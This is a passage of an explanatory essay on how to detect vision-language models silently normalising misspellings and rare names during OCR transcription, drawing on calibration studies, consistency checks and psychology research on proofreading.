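A language model can score a page by the average log-probability of its words. Garble such as "irnagery" is very improbable, so it lowers the average. Unlike a dictionary lookup, this check can also catch a real word that doesn't fit its sentence.

The score measures only the prior, P(t), without the image. If a VLM made an error because it gave its own prior too much weight, a second language model with a similar prior will also score the error highly. Suppose the VLM transcribes the misprint "prbolem" as "problem", and the second model gives "problem" a probability of 1 in 100 and "prbolem" 1 in 10 million. The wrong transcription then scores higher by 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. Averaged over a 500-word page, the error raises the score by only 0.023 per word.

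In the SceneFaith test, VLMs rewrote signs most often when a text-only model most strongly preferred the conventional spelling. A language-model score is most misleading in these cases. Transcriptions stuck in a loop can also score well, because a phrase becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions.

### Confidence scores

A traditional recogniser scores each character mainly by its shape. When the r of "burned" touches the n, the recogniser may split its score between "rn" and "m", and software can flag the word because one character's score falls below a threshold. Such a flag can expose an error even when the result is a real word.

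A VLM's token probabilities combine the image with the language prior. In the blurred register, where 70 of 100 entries are Smith and 30 are Smyth, a model that weighs both correctly gives "Smith" a probability of 70%. If the software sends every entry below 90% to a person, all 100 are checked. If the model gives the prior too much weight, with λ = 2.5, the probability rises to about 98% and all 30 errors pass unchecked. The threshold still catches the error on the clear image that favours Smyth by 81 to 1, where the same model gives the wrong "Smith" a probability of only 62%.

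Token probabilities can also make a correct copy look worse than a rewritten word. If a model copies the misspelling "prbolem" as four tokens with a probability of 80% each, the whole word's probability is about 41% (0.8⁴). Another model might output "problem" as a single token with a probability of 60%.

### How well calibrated are VLMs?

Confidence scores are calibrated if outputs with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends two measures. Expected calibration error groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is

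Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in output i, and yᵢ is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the 100 blurred names:

| Confidence in "Smith" | Share right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Even perfect calibration doesn't show which 30 names are wrong, because every entry has the same score. An overconfident group can also go unnoticed in an average. If the collection has 9,900 other words with 98% confidence and 98% of them are right, the gap between average confidence and accuracy for all 10,000 is only 0.3 percentage points.

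*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) measured how well different signals separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o extracted 1,339 fields, such as dates and tax numbers, from business invoices and got about 27% of them wrong. The table gives each signal's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
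| Confidence that the model states when asked | 0.692 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on signals from a separate OCR engine | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.928 |

The average token probability had a calibration error of 0.245. This suggests that average confidence was near 98% when 73% of the answers were right, much like the overconfident model in the register.

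Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, concludes that the document, not the model, causes extraction errors. The results don't support such a firm conclusion. The fairest comparison is between the first two trained classifiers, which differ by only 0.016 on a test set of 267 fields, and that difference could easily be chance. Token probabilities therefore seem to contain useful information that a simple average loses, but extracting it requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

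*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested similar signals on questions about text in images and videos. A threshold on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's token probability gave the correct decision, to answer or abstain, 66–68% of the time on four benchmarks. The published scores imply that always abstaining would have been correct 50–63% of the time. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors improved decision accuracy by 7.6% over the best other method, but they require access to the model's internals. The middle layers gave better signals than the last one.

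Both studies include errors of understanding, such as picking the wrong number from a page, so they are only indirect evidence of how well confidence identifies transcription errors. Kaltchenko (2025) tested transcription directly in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, using GPT-4o on scanned pages of mathematics. Kaltchenko calculated the entropy of the probabilities at each token, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely, and averaged it over short stretches of text. The vast majority of errors fell in the stretches with the highest entropy.

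This is encouraging, but the test used a small, selected set of pages, and the reported errors are mostly missing symbols, mismatched braces and garbled prose. A confident rewriting would have low entropy. For example, in the register, the entropy is 0.88 bits when the model gives the two names probabilities of 70% and 30%, but only 0.14 bits at 98% and 2%. *When Low CER is Not Enough* leaves open whether invented or substituted words coincide with measurable uncertainty.

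### Accepting only stable readings

Instead of relying on a model's probabilities, software can alter the image slightly and see whether the output changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, transcribed five versions of each image: the original and four that they had shifted, cropped or resized slightly. Their method works in three steps:

- It discards outputs that are too long for the visible text, and rejects the image if fewer than three outputs remain.
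- It takes the most common remaining output, provided that there is no tie and at least half of the outputs agree with it.
- It accepts this output only if the others don't differ from it too much on average.

Gong and colleagues compared this with accepting the outputs that had the highest average token log-probability. They set the threshold so that both methods accepted roughly the same share of images, between 89% and 96%. These are the mean CERs on IIIT5K, a set of 3,000 cropped words from photographs:

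| Model | All outputs (%) | Most confident outputs (%) | Stable outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemma3 4B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| GLM-OCR | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

For Gemma3, discarding the least confident 4% of outputs didn't lower the error rate. Stability worked better for all three models, although part of its advantage probably comes from its length limit, which the confidence threshold lacked.

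The large drop for LLaVA-Phi3 comes mainly from removing runaway outputs. Of the LLaVA-Phi3 outputs that the method accepted, 76.7% were exactly right. For every 1,000 images, the method accepts 895, of which about 209 are wrong, and rejects 105, of which about 91 are wrong. It catches only about 30% of the wrong outputs. Requiring 90% agreement instead of half reduces the share of accepted images to 68%.

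Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted errors were real words. Shifting an image should expose readings that depend on where the patch boundaries fall, as in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-OCR. But a model that consistently assigns "problem" a higher probability than "prbolem" will likely output "problem" for all five versions. The method also takes 4.5 times as long as a single transcription, and its tests cover only words and short crops.

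### When repeated runs agree on an invention

Running the model again on the same image is a weaker test. Greedy decoding gives the same output each time, apart from small numerical differences, so agreement is little evidence of accuracy. If the software samples tokens at random, the share of runs that output a word approximates the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives "Smith" a probability of 98%, five runs will all output "Smith" about 90% of the time, so their agreement is as misleading as the original probability and takes five times as much compute.

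A 2026 blog post by Source Library, a project that transcribes and translates old books, reports running two Gemini models three times each on a page from a Hebrew manuscript of the *Key of Solomon*, a book of magic. The cheaper model, Flash Lite, produced three identical outputs of 15,957 characters, mostly one repeated sentence about a great secret. The other model, Flash, produced three different outputs, one of which had 552 characters and described a silver amulet. Selecting the output that matched across runs would have meant choosing Flash Lite's repeated sentence.

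The post's comparison covers only three Hebrew pages and has no reference transcription, so Flash's readings are plausible but unconfirmed. Flash Lite's output also varied more than the three runs suggest. In later tests in the same post, it produced 12,050 and 10,096 characters for the same page. Adding some randomness to the choice of tokens reduced its agreement across runs on the Hebrew pages from 100% to 33%, the lowest possible value for three runs.

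Disagreement between runs can also be misleading. On Sanskrit pages, Flash's runs rarely matched exactly, but they were 98% the same character by character. Measuring similarity is therefore more informative than counting exact matches.

### Length, loops and script

On the Hebrew page, output length exposed the problem without a reference transcription. Source Library suggests flagging a page if one model's output is more than five times as long as another's, or more than three times the collection's median length. The second rule works better for books with similar pages than for archives that mix forms with dense reports. Unusually short outputs are also worth checking, because the model may have skipped text.

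Software can find loops by searching for repeated words. The single-word rule that Karamolegkou and colleagues used would miss a repeated sentence, so a check should search for repeated phrases too. It also has to allow for real repetition. For example, Flash's plausible reading of the Hebrew page contains the divine name "AGLA" three times in a row.

Output in the wrong script is easy to detect automatically if the page should contain only one script. When Source Library gave Flash a low-resolution image of the Hebrew page, Flash returned 122 characters in Mandaic script. This check is less useful for Greek editions, where Latin notes are normal.

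These checks catch severe failures, which were rare on the Arabic scans. They would miss a substitution such as "buried" for "burned", because it doesn't change the script or length of the output or introduce repetition.

### Comparison with an independent reader

A second system can expose a plausible wrong word if it doesn't make the same mistake. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2025) tested two ways of using a second VLM to check transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages, which people had scored for accuracy. In one, the second VLM judged the transcription. In the other, it transcribed the page itself, and the researchers measured how much the two texts differed. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the second VLM, comparing texts predicted the human scores with an F1 of 51.3, against 36.1 for judging.

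Comparison was better at finding bad pages than at confirming good ones. For transcriptions in the highest score band, judging did better than comparison with two of the three models tested. This makes comparison weaker at finding real-word errors, because a page with a single wrong name would still count as a good transcription.

The method relies on models agreeing when they are right and disagreeing when they are wrong. This held for the unreadable patch in the Uruguayan archive, where each VLM invented different words. It is less likely to hold for a misspelling such as "avejas", because two VLMs may both make the one obvious correction. Models from the same company may also share failures. On the Hebrew pages, the larger Gemini Pro, like Flash Lite, produced far too much text for both manuscripts, and its output was 45% similar to Flash Lite's but only 10% similar to Flash's.

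A traditional recogniser gives a more independent reading. Tesseract never restored a scrambled English word in FaithC4, so comparing its output word by word with olmOCR-2's would have flagged all of olmOCR-2's restorations, about 28 in every 1,000 scrambled words. Tesseract misread about 7 of every 1,000 scrambled words and olmOCR-2 about 48, so a person would have had to check at most about 55.

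The recogniser has to suit the material. Tesseract got most words wrong on the Arabic scans, so comparing its output with a VLM's would flag most of the words the VLM got right. Kraken would be far more useful there. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests combining the two types of system because they may fail in different places, but says this needs more testing.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) applies the idea to financial documents. After converting dates and numbers to a common format, its method looks for each value the VLM extracts among the words a separate OCR engine found on the page. A value with no match is probably wrong, and one with several matches is ambiguous. A wrong value can still pass if it appears elsewhere on the page, as "Smith" would in the parish register.

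Knowing which part of the image each word came from would prevent this. A CTC recogniser could then calculate the probabilities of "Smith" and "Smyth" from that part alone, without using the VLM's prior. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that systems link each extracted value to the image region that supports it, and that tests measure how often these links are correct. The links would also let a person see each flagged word next to the scan.

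## Why human readers miss plausible errors

Most software checks end with a person deciding whether a word is right, and that person, like the model, has expectations about what the text says. Psychologists have studied how the surrounding letters and words affect what people see, and which errors people overlook. Their experiments mostly used short English sentences rather than machine transcriptions, but they help to explain why an error that forms a real word, such as "buried", is harder to catch than a non-word such as "bumed".

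### Letters inside words

In the late 1960s, Gerald Reicher showed people a four-letter word such as WORD for a fraction of a second. He then covered it with a pattern and asked which of two letters had been in a certain position, such as D or K at the end. Because WORD and WORK are both common words, the first three letters didn't help people choose. They still chose correctly about 8 percentage points more often than when they had seen a single letter or a four-letter nonsense string.

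Wheeler (1970), in *Processes in Word Recognition*, tested whether this result had another explanation. He showed 36 people words from 48 sets, such as READ, HEAD, ROAD, REND and REAL. Some people saw READ and others saw HEAD, and both groups chose between R and H, so guessing the more common word would help with one word and hurt with the other. People got 76.1% of the letters right in words and 66.1% when the letter appeared alone, compared with the 50% expected from pure guessing. If people guessed only when they hadn't identified the letter, they identified about 52% of letters in words and 32% of single letters.

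All but four of the 36 did better on words. Delaying the choice by a second or two reduced the gap only to 8 points. Word frequency didn't explain the gap either. I and A are common words themselves, but people identified them correctly 65.6% of the time alone and 79.3% of the time inside a longer word. Wheeler concluded that people don't recognise the letters of a word independently.

This word-superiority effect shows that the rest of a word helps people identify its letters, which makes them more accurate on most pages. It is sometimes taken as proof that people see what they expect, but it doesn't show that much. In the parish register, the prior favours Smith over Smyth, whereas Wheeler balanced each pair of words so that a preference for one of them couldn't produce the effect. Reicher found that telling people the two possible letters in advance lowered their accuracy by about 8 points.

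### Letters people overlook

People searching a text for a particular letter miss it more often in function words such as "the" and "and". In 1976, Alice Healy described such errors on "the" as evidence that people read in units larger than letters.

Function words are also very common, so their frequency could be why readers miss letters in them. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) separated frequency from grammar by using Hebrew, which writes some function words as a single letter attached to the front of the next word. Words with such a prefix were no more frequent than the content words they were compared with, but people still missed the prefix letter more often. Some Hebrew strings can be read as either a prefix plus a word or one longer word, and people missed more letters when they read the string as having a prefix. The string was the same in both cases, so the difference must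 come from how people interpreted it.

In two eye-tracking experiments reported in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (2022), people detected errors in function words less often than errors in content words. Gemini made a function-word error in the English court rolls when it changed "ea" to "eam", both forms of a Latin pronoun. A checker who concentrates on names and dates could easily miss it.

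### Does letter order matter?

A message that spread online in September 2003 claimed that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. People often call this effect typoglycemia. Lee and colleagues compare VLM rewriting to it, and their scrambled words also keep the first and last letters in place.

Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge knew of no such research there. He traces the demonstration to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham. Rawlinson later recalled that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a page of muddled text.

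The claim is wrong. The phrase "magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" follows the rule, but most people will need some time to read it as "manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient". Davis explains that the original message is easy to read because its short words are unchanged or nearly so, its sentences are predictable, and none of its jumbled words spells another word. "Salt" and "slat", for example, differ only in letter order. One of his correspondents composed "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, or that the seraphs had pintos and petals.

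In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much swapped letters hinder reading by recording the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had swapped letters, all content words longer than four letters.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slower by (%) | Fixations per sentence | Fixations that went back (%) |
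|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11 | 11.4 | 17.6 |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36 | 13.0 | 21.5 |

Students accurately answered questions about sentences in which some words had jumbled letters, although half of the students said they hadn't understood a few words. Rayner and colleagues expect that reading would slow down more if every word were jumbled.

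Replacing letters slows people much more than swapping them. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues describe, reading took twice as long when similar letters replaced those inside a word ("pncblem"), three times as long when dissimilar letters did ("prkylem"), and four times as long when dissimilar letters replaced those at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Context can't fully replace the actual letters when people try to recover a word.

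Two swapped letters inside a word slow readers only slightly, and Davis notes that people are often unaware of such misspellings. If a VLM has already changed "prbolem" to "problem", someone who reads only the transcript won't slow down at all, because the misspelling is gone.

### Looking for wrong words

Proofreaders read more carefully than the students in that experiment because they know there are errors to find. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) compared two kinds of error, both made by swapping letters at matching positions. In one experiment, 48 people looked for misspellings that aren't words, such as "trcak" for "track". In the other, 48 different people looked for misspellings that are real words, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about runners training behind a high school.

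People detected 89% of the non-words and 81% of the wrong words, so they missed 11% and 19%. They also raised more false alarms when looking for wrong words, and flagged 3–4% of the correct sentences instead of about 2%. A combined measure of detection, d′, takes both rates into account:

d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of correct sentences flagged)

Here z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. The average d′ was 3.05 for non-words and 2.53 for wrong words.

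Schotter and colleagues also review older findings about which errors people miss. People notice "sleat" for "sleet" more often than "grean" for "green", apparently because they are more likely to misread a misspelling as the intended word when that word is common. They also notice "mile" in place of "male" more often than "mail", which sounds the same as "male".

Someone checking a VLM's transcription probably catches fewer of the wrong words than the 81% caught in the experiment. "Trial" makes no sense in the sentence about the runners, but a VLM's error can leave a sensible sentence, such as "He buried the letters." The experiment also had an error in a third of the sentences and gave people feedback after each answer. A person checking an archive might see hundreds of correct lines between errors and receive no feedback.

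False alarms become a larger problem when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lines contain a wrong word and that a checker performs as well as the people in the experiment. The checker would flag 16 of those lines and about 34 correct ones. The checker could tell which flagged lines were wrong only by comparing them with the scan, and would still miss the other four errors.

### Where proofreaders spend their time

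Schotter and colleagues also measured how long people looked at certain words in error-free sentences, first while reading for meaning and then while proofreading. Some sentences had either a common or a rare word in the same place, such as "metal" or "alloy". Others had either an expected or an unexpected word, such as "weeds" or "roses" after "The skilled gardener went outside to pull up the". The table gives the extra time people spent on the rare or unexpected word, including rereading.

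| Errors people looked for | Type of word | Extra time, reading (ms) | Extra time, proofreading (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-words | Rare | 16 | 51 |
| Non-words | Unexpected | 22 | 17 |
| Wrong words | Rare | 8 | 63 |
| Wrong words | Unexpected | 21 | 75 |

Both kinds of proofreading increased the extra time people spent on rare words. Only proofreading for wrong words increased the extra time they spent on unexpected words, which makes sense because readers detect a wrong word by noticing that it doesn't fit the sentence. This second increase was significant only in the total time spent on the word, not in the first look, so people probably identified the word first and checked its fit afterwards.

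This strategy works poorly for errors caused by a language prior, because the wrong word is usually the common or expected one. In the parish register, a proofreader would probably spend extra time on each "Smyth" that the VLM copied correctly and pass quickly over a "Smith" that should have been "Smyth".

Looking for wrong words is also slower than looking for non-words. For the sentences with rare or common words, people spent about 54% longer on the word than in ordinary reading when they were looking for wrong words, and about 13% longer when they were looking for non-words. An archive that estimates checking time from its experience with garbled OCR output may therefore allow too little for VLM output.

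### Familiar text and good readers

Many writers feel that their own mistakes are the hardest to see. *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) tested this intuition, and whether familiarity with a text makes it harder to proofread. Recent evidence that people's own text is harder for them to proofread is weak. The first experiment in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* found no difference between people's own text and someone else's. In the second, participants studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, but the difference was still small and not statistically significant.

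The same study found, as Schotter and colleagues did, that people detected wrong words less often than misspellings. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted how well people proofread. Reading comprehension, working memory and processing speed did not, so an archive can't assume that its best readers will be its best proofreaders.

### How far the comparison with VLMs goes

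VLM rewriting resembles human reading in some ways. Both people and VLMs handle familiar strings better than unfamiliar ones. People are more likely to overlook a misspelling in a common word, and VLMs rewrote SceneFaith's signs more often when the conventional spelling was much more probable than the printed one. Lee and colleagues also cite work in which language models recovered scrambled words at nearly human rates, so a VLM's decoder may well have the knowledge to unscramble words.

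However, similar errors don't prove that people and models read by similar mechanisms. Almost any system that has learned from ordinary text will do better on text that resembles it. Even Sabir and colleagues' small line recogniser made fewer errors on familiar letter sequences.

The tasks also differ. The students in Rayner and colleagues' experiment had to understand the sentences, so reading "probelm" as "problem" was correct. A VLM transcribing a page is supposed to reproduce the letters as printed. A person can understand a misspelled word and still copy the misspelling, and VLMs also copied most of FaithC4's scrambled words correctly. For a direct comparison, people would have to type out the same pages while researchers counted how often they restored the original words.

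People can also look again. The students paused and looked back more often when sentences were jumbled. Someone who still isn't sure can bring the page closer or find the same letter elsewhere in the clerk's handwriting. A VLM usually encodes the page only once. Its decoder can shift attention among the vision tokens, but it can't recover detail missing from them unless the software sends it an enlarged crop.

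People adapted their reading to the kind of error they were looking for. When Lee and colleagues told two VLMs not to correct anything, the models made fewer errors on altered pages but more on ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence that people and VLMs differ than it seems, because careful readers also raise false alarms and the experiments measured different things.

### One wrong surname and four readers

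Suppose a parish register has 700 Smiths and 100 Smyths, all clearly written. A VLM copies every Smith correctly but changes 30 of the Smyths to Smith. The transcript then has 730 Smiths, of which about 4% are wrong. One wrong entry reads "John Smith, miller", where the clerk wrote "John Smyth, miller".

A reader with only the transcript has almost no chance of noticing that "Smyth" has become "Smith", because Smith is a common name and fits the entry. If a traditional recogniser had produced "Srnyth", the reader would have seen the error and could probably have guessed the name. Readers who see garbled text also become wary of the rest of the page, whereas a fluent page gives them no reason to open the scan and may lead them to trust it too much. A conscientious reader could even make the transcript worse by "correcting" the 70 correct Smyths, which look like misspellings among 730 Smiths.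 That would raise the number of wrong names from 30 to 100.

A reader with the page image can tell "Smyth" from "Smith", because the y has a tail below the line and the i doesn't. But the transcript doesn't show which of the 730 entries to check, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take about two hours. Reading the name in the image before the transcript is a sensible precaution, since a person who has just read "Smith" may expect to see it. Someone who searches the transcript for "Smyth" and opens only the matching pages will see the 70 correct entries but miss John's.

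A reader who knows the local families may catch the error without checking the image. If the Smyths owned the mill for three generations, "John Smith, miller" looks suspicious. This knowledge is also a prior, but a more accurate one for this parish than the VLM's. It works only for people the reader already knows about, so an unrecorded Smyth who moved to the parish for a year would stay mistranscribed as "Smith". It can also mislead the reader, because the mill might really have employed a John Smith. It is most useful for choosing which entries to compare with the image. The specialists who examined the court rolls likewise combined their knowledge of medieval documents with the manuscript itself.

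**A reader who can't read the script** has the image but can get little evidence from it. Suppose John's descendant never learned the clerk's old style of handwriting. She could still compare shapes. If the third letter of John's surname has a tail and the third letter in most other entries labelled "Smith" doesn't, the two names are probably different, though she wouldn't know what either letter was. She could also count the entries to see whether the VLM had skipped or added any. With a script as unfamiliar as Syriac, she might not even notice that the output was in Arabic letters.

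This reader, who depends most on the transcription, is the least able to check it, so she needs help from someone who can read the handwriting. If that person checks 50 of the 730 Smiths at random, there is still about an 11% chance that all 50 will be correct.
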